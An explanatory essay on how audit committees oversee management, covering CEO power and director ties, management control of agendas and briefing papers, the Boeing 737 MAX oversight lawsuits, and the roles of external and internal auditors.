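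The difference is plausible because a former colleague may know how the chief executive behaves under pressure and which optimistic forecasts to distrust, while a friend from a charity board may mainly want to protect the friendship. The survey by Wilbanks and colleagues also linked personal ties to less committee activity against fraud. Even so, Bruynseels and Cardinaels go too far when they say, as quoted by Carrier Management (2013), that such apparently independent committees "offer little to no monitoring at all". Worse average results among companies with friendship ties do not show that their committees did almost nothing.

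### When expertise stops helping

Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, give reason to doubt that a company can fix weak oversight just by appointing better experts. They combined ten characteristics of chief executives into an index of power and used weaknesses in internal control to judge how well the audit committee monitored. Every committee in their sample was fully independent, so they compared committees by their members' financial expertise.

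When the chief executive had little power, companies with more expert audit committees had fewer control weaknesses. This advantage shrank steadily as the chief executive's power grew, and disappeared when that power was high enough. The pattern was stronger where chief executives gained more from insider trading, as we would expect if they had something to protect from scrutiny.

Lisic and colleagues report that chief executives' involvement in selecting directors does not explain their results, so power must affect experts after they have joined. Bedford and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which the chief executive withholds financial information from the experts. Better information would help an expert who lacks it, but might not help one who sees the problem and decides not to press it.

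Control weaknesses are an ambiguous measure of oversight, however. Lisic and colleagues treat fewer weaknesses as a sign of good monitoring, whereas Bruynseels and Cardinaels treat fewer reports of them by auditors as a sign of bad monitoring. Both can be right, because a weakness is reported only if it exists and someone is willing to report it. At a company with a dominant chief executive, experts may fail to prevent weaknesses, or the company may be better at keeping them quiet. Either could reduce the correlation between expertise and known weaknesses. Both would be failures of oversight, but only the first means that the controls got worse.

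An earlier study by Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011), *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, avoids this measure. It looked at restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. Bedford and colleagues cite it as evidence from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that a chief executive's influence over nominations matters. Chief executives could then sit openly on nominating committees, so their involvement is easier to observe than in later years, when researchers have to infer it from social ties, interviews or incomplete disclosures.

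### Other explanations

Powerful chief executives and weak controls may have a common cause. A founder who still runs a fast-growing company and owns much of its stock, for example, would score highly on either index of power. Her company might also have weak controls because its accounting department had not kept up with its sales, even if nobody on the audit committee had deferred to her.

A common cause could explain why companies with powerful chief executives have more control weaknesses. It less easily explains Lisic and colleagues' finding that expertise stops helping as power grows. The common cause would also have to make experts less useful, perhaps because a committee that meets a few times a year cannot help a chaotic company. That is possible, but it requires a further assumption. Bedford and colleagues account for company age, acquisitions, losses and several other differences,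 but they acknowledge that comparing companies in this way limits what they can say about causes.

They tested another explanation more thoroughly, that good accountants avoid powerful chief executives, and found little support for it. The shortage of experts at these executives' companies was no smaller in states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors, as it should have been if accountants feared lawsuits. Nor was it smaller at companies on *Fortune*'s list of admired companies, which should have attracted accountants who cared about their reputations. Experts at companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to leave and were paid less, although reluctant recruits would presumably have demanded more.

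The tests involving lawsuits and reputation are more convincing than those involving departures and pay. Data on departures and pay cover only people who accepted a seat, so they provide little evidence about accountants who declined one. They may even reflect the selection that Bedford and colleagues suspect, because someone who likes the chief executive would be willing to stay for less money.

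Weak monitoring may also be a sensible choice. Adams and Ferreira argue in *Strong managers, weak boards?* that we cannot judge a board's monitoring without considering the chief executive's other incentives, such as an ownership stake. Shareholders may need less protection from someone who will lose a lot of money if the company does badly. This argument applies reasonably well to wasteful spending but less well to the accounts, because a chief executive who plans to sell shares benefits from inflated profits.

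Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, make a more direct case for close relations. In their model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors what he knows, they can give better advice, but they can also monitor him more closely and take over decisions. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he has more reason to withhold information. He may tell a friendlier board more, and shareholders can be better off with one.

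Some evidence fits this view. Journal of Accountancy summarizes research on more than 2,000 companies. Those whose boards monitored intensively had less earnings management, but the boards gave worse strategic advice and reduced the company's value. *Directors' social networks reduce risk of corporate failure* (Hinks, 2022) reports UK research in which companies were less likely to fail if their nominations committee was not independent.

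The argument is weaker for audit committees than for whole boards. An audit committee exists mainly to monitor, and it can learn from the external auditor even if the chief executive is unwilling to talk. Companies can also survive for years with misleading accounts, so a lower failure rate doesn't show that their audit committees were doing their job. If the information friends receive outweighed their leniency, Bruynseels and Cardinaels should have found better oversight where friendship ties existed, but they found worse oversight. Their result for advice networks is easier to reconcile with Adams and Ferreira, because useful information might offset some loyalty.

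Deaths offer a better test of cause because companies do not choose when they happen. *External Social Networks and Earnings Management* studied listed companies from 2000 to 2017 and found that earnings management fell after a socially connected executive or director died. It compared the change at affected companies with the change at others, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the result. But the ties it studied were between companies, so the result does not apply directly to a chief executive and an audit committee. Ties from past work also had a greater effect than ties from education or social activities, which complicates the contrast between friends and colleagues.

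Bruynseels suggests that regulators consider making companies publish the social ties between executives and directors, and Bedford and colleagues want fuller disclosure about accounting experts. Either change would help investors who cannot afford the commercial databases. Regulators would have to enforce any new rule, because about three quarters of new independent directors joined boards without the disclosure that the SEC already requires.

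## Setting the agenda

Even expert members with no ties to the chief executive can only judge the matters that reach them. An audit committee has time to look at only a small part of the company's business, so somebody has to choose which part. Agenda control is the power to decide which matters reach the committee, when, and in what form. The chair usually makes the final decision on the agenda, but company staff do most of the work of preparing it, because they know what is going on in the company and which filings are due.

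It is sensible for management's staff to help the chair prepare the audit committee's agenda, because the chair would miss a great deal without their help. But this also lets executives choose which of their own problems the committee hears about.

### From calendar to meeting

Suppose that in January a company's internal auditors find that a subsidiary has been recording sales before customers accept the goods. The amounts are small so far, and the finance director would like to fix the problem without bringing it to the audit committee.

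The agenda starts with an annual calendar, which assigns each of the committee's duties to a meeting. *Attributes and Procedures of the Audit Committee and the Audit Committee Chair*, a book chapter that draws on a survey and nine case studies, found that committees met four times a year on average. The nine companies fixed the dates in advance to fit the cycle of main board meetings, and the committee normally met before the board did. This order lets the committee report to the board while its work is fresh, but it can leave little time to send anything back before the board meets. In our example, the calendar might schedule internal audit's report for May, after the company has published its annual results. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the calendar is copied from last year's, a new problem has to displace something already on it.

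A few weeks before each meeting, the company secretary or someone in the finance department drafts the agenda from the calendar. The drafter asks executives and auditors what they want to raise, and can leave the subsidiary out on the grounds that the facts are incomplete, the matter is operational, or another committee covers it, any of which may be true. The drafter can also postpone the item for a quarter, and then for another, or put it under a broad heading such as "accounting update". If the finance director and the external auditor have already agreed on the accounting, there may seem to be nothing left to discuss.

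The chair then reviews the draft, often in a call with the finance director. The chair can add, remove or reorder items, but the draft does not show what the drafter left off. Management can make changes harder by sending the draft late, when the presenters have already prepared. If the chair asks only whether the agenda looks complete, the answer will probably be yes. It is better to ask the head of internal audit, without executives on the call, what internal audit wanted to present.

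The order of items matters because meetings overrun. If discussion of a subsidiary comes last, after the earnings release and a long presentation on tax, members may have to choose between discussing it properly and joining the board meeting. Some committees also use a consent agenda, a group of routine items that they approve together without discussion. This leaves more time for harder subjects, as long as none of them are in the group.

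Each item carries a label, typically "for information", "for discussion" or "for decision". If management lists the subsidiary for information, the paper may explain that the subsidiary has corrected its procedures. Members will probably note this without asking whether sales in earlier quarters were reported correctly. Management can also present a matter as settled by listing it for decision with only one option and a filing deadline that evening. The label alone proves little, since the listing rules mostly ask US committees to review and discuss. It matters more whether members could still change anything when they saw the item.

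### Why the record of votes is no help

In their 1962 essay *Two Faces of Power*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz explained why this kind of influence is hard to see. They criticized researchers such as Robert Dahl, who had studied power by looking at who got their way in contested decisions. A politics textbook from Salt Lake Community College notes that Dahl's approach makes analysis easier because it deals with observable outcomes, but also draws attention to the obvious. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also have power when they can confine decisions to issues that are safe for them, through an institution's procedures or through shared beliefs about what is proper to bring up. The following year they called this "nondecision-making".

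In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when it comes, so the minutes would show general agreement. He may fear seeming disloyal, expect no support, or think that any remedy would get lost in the university's procedures.

Two audit committees might each approve all 40 items put to them in a year. At one company nothing else deserved the committee's attention, while at the other the finance director kept a 41st item, the subsidiary's early sales, off the draft agenda. A researcher who read all the minutes could not tell the two companies apart, because the finance director made that choice before the meeting and nobody recorded it as one.

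*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the idea does not help empirical analysis, and that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control from the general bias of an institution. Both objections apply to audit committees. Thousands of matters never reach a committee, and most of them shouldn't. To show that management controlled the agenda, we would need evidence that a missing item was important and that someone had the chance to put it forward. Such evidence is more likely to be in draft agendas, emails and internal audit's files than in the minutes. Even with that evidence, it may be unclear whether an executive hid the item or everyone, including the directors, thought it was somebody else's job.

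### What committee members say about their agendas

Surveys of audit committee members tend to focus more on what would improve their meetings than on who writes the agenda. This makes it hard to say how often management drafts the agenda or how often the chair changes the draft.

Audit committee members have complained about their agendas. The NC State ERM Initiative's *Audit Committee Member Survey* summarizes answers from about 280 members at US public companies in late 2008 and early 2009. Some 42 percent said that better prioritizing of agenda issues would make meetings more effective, and 30 percent wanted better agendas. More than half, 54 percent, were concerned that nobody had clearly divided the oversight of significant business risks between the full board and its committees. In those conditions, an important risk can easily stay off every agenda even if management does not try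 to keep it off.

More recently, Deloitte's *2025 Audit Committee Practices Report* listed agenda setting among several ways to improve meetings, but members most often chose better presentations (40 percent). In the newest report, *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, which had close to 250 responses, 41 percent put better discussion and challenge among their three best opportunities for improvement. The surveys used different questions, and members may notice a dull presentation more easily than a subject missing from the agenda, so we can't conclude that agendas have improved since 2009.

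Advice based on these surveys suggests who prepares the meetings. The Center for Audit Quality's *Voices from the Audit Committee* (2026) followed up the 2025 survey by interviewing 27 directors. In *Directors Speak*, Morrison (2026) selected the recommendations most relevant to corporate secretaries and other governance professionals. Most of these professionals are company employees, so even a secretary who wants to help the committee may be reluctant to add an item that the finance director has asked to leave off.

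### Boeing before the two crashes

Boeing is the best-documented case of a board that allegedly left a vital subject, safety, off its regular agenda. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety.

Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, makes such claims very hard to win. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they had. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery, allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead. Her ruling, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), decided a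 motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge accepts the shareholders' well-pleaded facts as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. The account that follows is therefore the shareholders' allegations, although they based much of it on internal documents obtained from Boeing.

According to the allegations, the audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk but concentrated on financial risks. Its charter did not mention airplane safety, its yearly reviews of compliance risk did not cover it, and no other board committee was responsible for it. The full board had no schedule for discussing safety and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers sometimes reported on safety, but only when they chose to, and they mostly shared favorable news. Warnings that managers had seen did not reach the directors.

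The alleged events after the Lion Air crash show how management can control when a board discusses a subject, as well as which subjects it discusses. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the crash roughly a week after it happened. He later invited the directors to an optional call on the day after Thanksgiving. The shareholders said that the board accepted management's assurances about the plane, treated the crash largely as a problem of publicity and litigation, and began to discuss safety regularly only after the second crash.

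Boeing's directors disputed this account. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they pointed out that the court had ruled on a partial record and said they were confident that the full record would help them. No court decided whether it would, because the parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million and governance reforms.

If the allegations are true, Boeing's board gave management nearly complete agenda control over safety. The allegations do not establish that management sought that control. Directors and managers may both have thought that safety was the responsibility of the engineers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers. The audit committee's remit probably made this worse, because anyone who asked who was monitoring Boeing's risks could have been told, correctly, that the audit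 committee was.

The allegations also do not establish whether a regular safety item on the agenda would have prevented the crashes. Directors would have had to learn about a particular weakness in the plane's flight-control software, and a quarterly slide might not have mentioned it, though a regular item would at least have given them an occasion to ask.

### The safety committee and the door plug

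Boeing's board formed an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. The settlement later included the committee among its governance reforms, along with a requirement for at least three directors with relevant expertise. Shareholders sued again, and *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board that discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The safety committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received regular reports on manufacturing risks, and Boeing was supposed to tell the board or the committee about significant safety incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

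On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the plane's fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing workers had removed four bolts and opened the door plug. They closed it without putting the bolts back, without a quality inspection, and without a record of the removal. The FAA's audit of Boeing then found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

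Some related problems had been on the agenda for years. Boeing told the directors about defective fuselages from Spirit, inexperienced workers, and employees who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. According to a 2023 report to the audit committee, this last problem had been "steady" since 2021, and management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement.

Zurn dismissed the second lawsuit in August 2026. She found that the shareholders had described general business risks, risks that management was already working on, and problems unconnected with the accident. None of these showed that the directors had knowingly ignored a warning that required them to act. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with routine reports to the board, and she was reluctant to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm defended the directors,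 emphasize how much deference the ruling gives boards.

Nobody knows how many errors the safety committee prevented, so this sequence doesn't show that it was useless. The 2018 and 2019 crashes involved the design of the plane, and the 2024 accident involved work in a factory that had lost many experienced people in the pandemic. We can't determine the average effect of safety committees from a single company with no comparison group. The ruling also doesn't show that the oversight was good, because directors can avoid bad faith and still fail to press management hard enough.

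Regular discussion of safety did not prevent a serious manufacturing failure, and the wrongly certified work suggests one reason. In the judge's view, management was monitoring the risk and trying to reduce it, which was enough to defeat a claim of bad faith. But an item can come up at every meeting and get the same answer each time, so to call the oversight substantive, we would also want to know whether the directors ever set a deadline for improvement or demanded something different when the second year's figures were no better.

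Production targets are similarly ambiguous. In April 2022 management forecast that 737 MAX production would reach 38 planes a month by the end of the year. By December it had moved the date to mid-2023, in a presentation that marked staffing and quality as risks. Zurn treated such delays as support for the presumption that the board had acted in good faith. But the shareholders alleged that Boeing had been unable to keep to its schedule, so the delay does not show that directors changed the target out of concern about safety.

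Reports to the audit committee in 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal compliance actions from the FAA. The shareholders said that these should have warned the directors about missing records of removed parts, the kind of record that nobody made for the door plug. Zurn answered that the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the FAA's actions were about. If the directors did not know, the subject had reached their agenda without the detail that might have worried them.

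The two rulings give boards a reason to put safety on the agenda whether or not they intend to do much about it. After the first, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reported a law firm's advice that documenting oversight was perhaps even more important, for litigation purposes, than the oversight itself. In the second, such documentation helped the directors win. The absence of a vital subject from a board's agendas is still strong evidence of a gap in oversight, but its presence is weaker evidence of oversight now that lawyers recommend including it.

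### What a chair can do

A chair who distrusts management's draft agenda can have the committee write its own. The external auditor and the head of internal audit would send proposals directly to the chair, and management would add its items afterwards. This stops the finance director from filtering what the auditors want to raise. But it takes time that part-time directors may not have, and a chair who writes the agenda alone may leave out something important through ignorance. A committee with no staff will probably ask the company secretary for help. A reasonable compromise is to let management write the draft but require it to list every proposed item it left off, with the reason. The list would provide a record that we would expect to be missing, given Bachrach and Baratz's argument. Company lawyers may dislike the list because shareholders could obtain it in a lawsuit, and some managers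 would stop making proposals in writing.

Standing items, which come up at fixed intervals whether or not there is news, keep a subject from being forgotten. Many committees already treat cybersecurity this way. It was on the agenda every quarter for 71 percent of the 237 respondents to a Deloitte and Center for Audit Quality survey, according to Accounting Today's *Audit committees eye cybersecurity, risk management*. Standing items would have closed the gap that shareholders alleged at Boeing before 2019. However, they take up time at every meeting and cover only subjects that someone thought of in advance. People who give the same presentation every quarter also tend to stop thinking about it. It helps to attach a question to the item, such as what has become worse since the last meeting, and to drop items that no longer need the committee's attention.

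Events can also force a matter onto the agenda. A committee might decide to discuss any serious internal audit finding that stays open for 90 days, any complaint about a senior executive, or any restatement of a subsidiary's figures. Management then cannot choose the timing, as long as everyone agrees that the event has happened. But a manager usually decides whether a finding is serious, and can rate it one grade lower. A committee that sets the thresholds too low will spend its meetings on trivial matters. Triggers also depend on records. Boeing's rule about reporting incidents within 24 hours could not reveal the missing bolts before the flight, because nobody had recorded their removal.

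Most committees probably benefit more from a few standing items and a few triggers than from full control of the draft agenda, because standing items and triggers work even when the chair is busy or too trusting. The chair still needs to speak to the auditors directly to learn of matters that neither covers.

Several signs suggest that management has taken control of the committee's agenda. The chair cannot name an item he or she added in the past year. The head of internal audit has to send proposals through the finance director. Difficult matters are listed only for information after management has acted on them, or they drop off the agenda without anyone reporting that they are closed. An agenda that hardly changes from year to year is a weaker sign, because the law requires much of it, but the rest should change when the business does.

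Investors cannot see most of this, but they can compare the main risks in a company's annual report with the charters of its board committees. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) advised boards to make a similar comparison, and to match their regular internal reports to the risks of the business. A match would not prove that the committees discuss the risks well. But if none of an airplane maker's committee charters mentions safety, shareholders have reason to question the board even without seeing its minutes.

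## Briefing papers and other sources of information

An audit committee learns most of what it knows about an agenda item from management briefings, the papers and presentations that executives prepare. This is hard to avoid, because the people who understand the company's records work for the finance director, and members who visit a few times a year cannot read the ledgers. Executives can also brief members on a subject without telling them much about it, as may have happened with Boeing's reports on the FAA's investigations.

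According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (2026), a director who serves on the board and several committees may receive hundreds of pages in the days before the meetings. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that half of organizations had heard from directors in the previous two years that the materials were too long. Long papers can leave members knowing very little, because a director with one free weekend to read them may miss the most important sentence even when executives have disclosed everything.

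### From a sales office to a slide

Suppose again that the subsidiary records sales before customers accept the goods, but this time nobody at head office wants to hide anything. In the last week of December, a sales clerk enters 14 machines as sold, for a total of $6 million. She knows that five of the customers have complained that their machines failed acceptance tests, and that her manager told her to enter the sales anyway because the office was short of its annual target.

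The subsidiary's accountant reports to head office on a standard form. He writes, correctly, that sales of $6 million were awaiting customer acceptance at the end of the year. Head office does not learn why, because the form has no space for the manager's instruction and the accountant leaves out the failed tests, expecting the engineers to fix the machines in January.

A team at head office combines the forms from 30 subsidiaries. The company has annual sales of $4 billion, so the team describes the $6 million as a minor timing difference at one of the smaller businesses. A reader can no longer tell that the $6 million was a large part of that subsidiary's quarterly sales, or that all 14 sales came in the same week.

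The finance director's staff reduce a 20-page memo to one slide for the audit committee. Next to "revenue controls" they put an amber marker and the words "improvements under way". A member who asks about the marker will probably be told about a training course. The slide doesn't identify any subsidiary, amount or person, so members have little chance of asking a good question.

Each of these steps is defensible, and summarizing can also add information. The team at head office might notice that three other subsidiaries had the same problem in December, which the clerk could not have known. But the manager's instruction disappeared first, even though it was the best evidence of whether the company had a bookkeeping problem or the beginnings of a fraud. An executive who wanted to hide the problem could do so without lying, by summarizing a little more. Some boards now add another step by using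 AI to summarize the papers before reading them, according to Deloitte's *Board use of AI*.

### How members rate what they receive

In EY's *Inside the effective board*, 72 percent of directors put the quality and flow of information from management among the top three influences on a board's effectiveness.

The 2008–09 survey of US audit committee members is summarized in the NC State ERM Initiative's *Increasing Oversight by Audit Committees*. Members thought their oversight was least effective largely in areas where they also worried about the quality of their information, including fraud and information technology. They were more confident about financial statements and disclosures. Forty-six percent wanted their briefing papers to include more comparisons with the rest of the industry, and 41 percent wanted the papers to identify important issues better.

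Poor information may have weakened the oversight, but members who knew little about technology may have found any paper on it unsatisfactory. Financial statements also differ from the other subjects because an outside firm checks them, and this second source may have made members more confident about them.

More recently, Accounting Today's *CAQ, Deloitte gauge audit committee priorities* reported that all 27 directors interviewed by the Center for Audit Quality rated the quality of presentations as high, although 22 thought that presentations often left little time for discussion. The high ratings are weak evidence that members are well informed. A director can judge whether a presentation is clear, but needs another source of information to judge what the presenter left out, so directors would probably have rated the slide about revenue controls highly too.

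### The legal protection for relying on reports

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, their directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information that its officers and employees present. They may also rely on an outside expert if the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. A casebook note, H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, gives the practical reason: nobody can expect directors to verify every detail.

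Uebler (2010) explains in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they make a business decision. They breach this duty of care only through gross negligence, and reliance on a report can be a defense. But the Delaware Court of Chancery has rejected the defense in loyalty cases, such as those in which a director had a personal interest in a deal. Uebler, a Delaware lawyer, thought this unfair to directors who had honestly relied on bad advice.

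Section 141(e) gives a cautious director some reason to ask for a formal report and accept it without further inquiry. She is protected if she relies on the finance director's report. Investigating further adds little protection, and she may discover something that makes it harder to claim later that she relied on the report in good faith. Company lawyers also have a reason to make sure that a report exists on every subject, which may help explain why the briefing papers run to hundreds of pages.

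This incentive is probably modest. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from personal liability for damages for breaching the duty of care, so many directors had little to fear anyway. Without some protection, few sensible people would join an audit committee, because they would be guaranteeing the accuracy of papers they did not write. Section 141(e) also covers a committee that relies on an adviser it hired. But the committee has to find, brief and supervise that adviser, whereas management provides its report without being asked.

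### The external auditor

To check a briefing, a committee needs an independent channel, meaning a source of information that doesn't pass through management. The external auditor should be the best one, because auditors work for another firm and have seen many of the underlying records. In our example, they might have tested some of the December sales and asked to see the customers' acceptance forms.

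Auditors and finance directors often work out together what the committee will hear. *Communication of the external auditor with the audit committee* (Compernolle, 2018) is based on 53 interviews with people involved in the audit committees of 22 large French companies, including auditors, finance directors, committee chairs and other members. Committee members expected the external auditors to be transparent, but the auditors also had to preserve the managers' "face" by giving the impression that what they and the managers told the committee was consistent. The auditors tried to do both, mostly by preparing at length with finance directors before the meeting.

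Compernolle describes this as impression management, borrowing from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to the theater. The people managing the impressions of the company's audit committee included the auditors who were supposed to inform it. The auditors could bring a problem into the open, but doing so could damage their relationship with the finance director, whose cooperation they needed.

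These preparations can help oversight, since auditors can use them to correct mistakes or win an argument. But when the two sides' accounts agree, the committee cannot tell which one gave way. A member could learn more by asking the auditor what changed in the papers over the previous two weeks, and why.

Auditors also depend on management for explanations. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* describes an experiment in which Joe and her colleagues asked 67 senior auditors to audit an imaginary company. Some read confident statements from its managers and others read hesitant ones. When the company was high-risk, auditors relied more on the confident managers and planned fewer, less reliable tests. Confidence made no such difference when the company was low-risk, so it misled auditors where they most needed to be careful. If this also happens in real audits, a committee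 that hears the same explanation from the finance director and the auditor may not be hearing two independent accounts.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors work inside the company all year and can investigate problems wherever they arise. Many heads of internal audit answer to the committee for their findings and to an executive for their budget, pay and daily work. This arrangement is meant to let them bring bad news to the committee without asking permission.

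For *The Evaluation of Corporate Governance*, Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 29 heads of internal audit at US public companies, who had 27 years' professional experience on average. All 25 who were asked how they reported problems said they generally went to management first. They had good reasons to do so, since managers could correct factual mistakes and prepare a solution, and the committee did not have to spend time on trivial problems.

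But this also gave managers a chance to change the message. One head of internal audit described requests to "soften the blow", another to spread a message out over time, and a third to wait because a solution was only a few months away. One lost their job after telling management about a problem but before they could next report it to the committee. Another said that the biggest obstacle to speaking frankly was that the company pays most internal auditors and can fire them.

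Some heads of internal audit found ways around management. One would ask the committee's chair to raise a question in the meeting, so that executives could not blame the auditor for answering it. Another, who discovered the night before a board meeting that someone had withheld an issue from the papers, left an envelope with the details at the chair's seat. These stories show that a determined auditor can reach the committee, but also that an auditor with a formal right to report to it may still need to use informal means.

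Surveys suggest that this kind of pressure is common. In a survey of about 500 North American heads of internal audit, nearly 55 percent said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and about 49 percent had been told not to audit high-risk areas, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. The magazine CFO reports a lower figure, 23 percent, from a survey of more than 14,500 internal auditors in 166 countries, though another 11 percent preferred not to answer. The figure may be lower because this survey covered internal auditors of all ranks, and junior staff may never receive such requests. Neither survey figure measures how many auditors complied.

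Reporting directly to the committee may not solve the problem. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than when they had to report it to management, and they rated the risk lower when reporting to the committee. This suggests that the committee needs to protect the people who bring it bad news, and to react calmly when they do. It does not mean that companies should send fraud reports to management instead, because an accurate rating is of little use to the committee if it stays with the finance director.

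Internal auditors may also not see themselves as the committee's watchdogs. Roussy (2013), in *Internal auditors' roles*, interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. They believed they should mainly serve the top manager and the organization, and they put the top manager before the audit committee. Roussy describes them as helpers, protectors and keepers of secrets. Government departments have no shareholders and their managers face different pressures, so these findings may not apply to companies. But Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), in *Internal Audit*, also found heads of internal audit teaming up with managers. The study used interviews and one organization's documents to examine how these auditors accounted for their work to audit committees each year. The auditors presented their own work, and especially the management team, in a flattering light.

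If anything, both groups of interviews probably understate the problem, since few auditors would falsely claim to have kept secrets from the people they report to. However, Roussy and Rodrigue examined the documents of only one organization, so we cannot tell how common the flattering reports are.

### Complaints, advisers and visits

An anonymous complaints line lets the sales clerk tell the committee about her manager's instruction to enter sales early without going through the accountant, head office or the finance director. But a company lawyer or personnel manager may open the complaints first and decide which ones concern accounting. If the clerk writes that her manager bullied her into entering the sales early, her complaint could be filed under workplace conduct. The committee might then see only the number of complaints, such as twelve received and eleven closed.

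A hotline may receive few complaints because there are few problems, or because employees are afraid to use it or have never heard of it. A useful complaint also indicates that other controls missed the problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that if whistleblowers are the ones who discover violations, the company's own evaluation is probably poor. The committee can protect the hotline by having an outside firm send every complaint to the chair and the company at the same time, before anyone classifies it, although the chair would then have to read many minor complaints.

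When an audit committee doubts the finance director, its strongest source of information is advisers it hires itself, because they can demand documents and interview staff. Management can still influence the advisers' findings by recommending a firm that hopes for other work from the company, narrowing the question, or choosing the documents. If the committee asks only whether the accounting treatment was permissible, the advisers may answer accurately without mentioning any failed tests.

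Many directors have cheaper sources of advice. The Hoover Institution's *Director Kitchen Cabinets* surveyed 79 directors of public and private companies and found that they widely relied on networks of paid and unpaid advisers. A retired audit partner could tell a committee member that sales in the last week of December deserve a close look, but the member could not show her the company's contracts without breaching confidentiality.

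Finally, members can visit the company's operations. In the 2008–09 survey, 45 percent said they never visited its foreign operations, although 49 percent were not fully satisfied with how it managed the risks of emerging markets. A member walking around a warehouse might see 14 machines that the company has supposedly sold, but will not find a false entry. Management can easily stage a visit, because executives usually choose the site and date, and the local manager can prepare the staff and stay in the room. Visits are more useful if the committee chooses the site based on internal audit's findings and talks to the local accountant in private.

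These channels are less separate than they look on an organization chart. The external auditor may use internal audit's work, internal audit may investigate the complaints, and both may start from the same memo by the finance director. When three sources agree, the committee should ask where each got its information before relying on their agreement.

### How explanations persuade members

Even with good information, audit committee members have to decide whether management's explanations are adequate. Rose and Rose (2008), in *Management Attempts to Avoid Accounting Disclosure Oversight*, tested how well members do this in a laboratory experiment. Forty experienced audit committee members judged both sufficient and insufficient explanations for management's accounting decisions.

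Members with less financial knowledge were more likely both to accept the insufficient explanations and to reject the sufficient ones. Knowledge therefore seems to have helped members tell good explanations from bad ones, rather than simply making them stricter. If a committee with little expertise resolves to be tougher, it may obstruct honest managers without catching dishonest ones.

Members who were more inclined to trust people in general were also more likely to accept insufficient explanations. In a further experiment, *The effects of trust and management incentives on audit committee judgments*, Rose, Rose and Dibben found that when management had an incentive to manipulate earnings, less trusting members were more likely to support the external auditor and to think that management was being deceptive. This is a problem for companies that choose directors for their chemistry with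 the chief executive, because trusting people are probably easier to get along with.

Forty people is a small sample, and participants in an experiment cannot telephone the auditor or recall how the finance director behaved last year. They also have no friendship to protect. Real committee members may do better because they have more information, or worse because it is unpleasant to disbelieve a colleague.

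### What experienced chairs do

Chairs have some ways of dealing with these problems. Free, Trotman and Trotman (2021), in *How Audit Committee Chairs Address Information-Processing Barriers*, interviewed 24 audit committee chairs at leading Australian companies. The paper treats the committee as a group that has to gather, share and interpret information. A committee can fail at this even when one of its members has the information. For example, a member who once ran a sales office might recognize the December pattern but assume that the accountants have dealt with it.

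The researchers identified six mechanisms that the chairs used:

- choosing the committee's members;
- holding meetings before the formal meeting;
- handling disagreements between management and the auditors;
- running the formal meeting;
- encouraging members to be skeptical;
- selecting the external auditor.

Only some of these practices bring in new information. The others help members use what they already have, which may be as important if the papers run to hundreds of pages. The interviews record what experienced chairs do, but they do not show that committees that adopt these practices oversee management better.

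The most direct remedy for a slide with too little detail is to talk to managers before the meeting. *Effective audit committee leadership* (Tapestry Networks, 2020) describes one chair who met the head of internal audit for an hour before each meeting to go through the presentation line by line. Some chairs also met the heads of the company's divisions. A chair who does this can find out what the amber marker refers to. The chair should then tell the other members what changed because of the conversation, since they see only the finished presentation.

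### When it is reasonable to rely on a summary

Part-time overseers have to rely on summaries. FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* describes *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, a review of almost 300 research articles that identified ten barriers to effective monitoring by boards. Asking for more raw information would not remove the barriers, because members already struggle to read what they have. Chief executives rely on summaries too, so a committee that accepts one has not failed at its job. It is more useful to ask which summaries the committee should accept.

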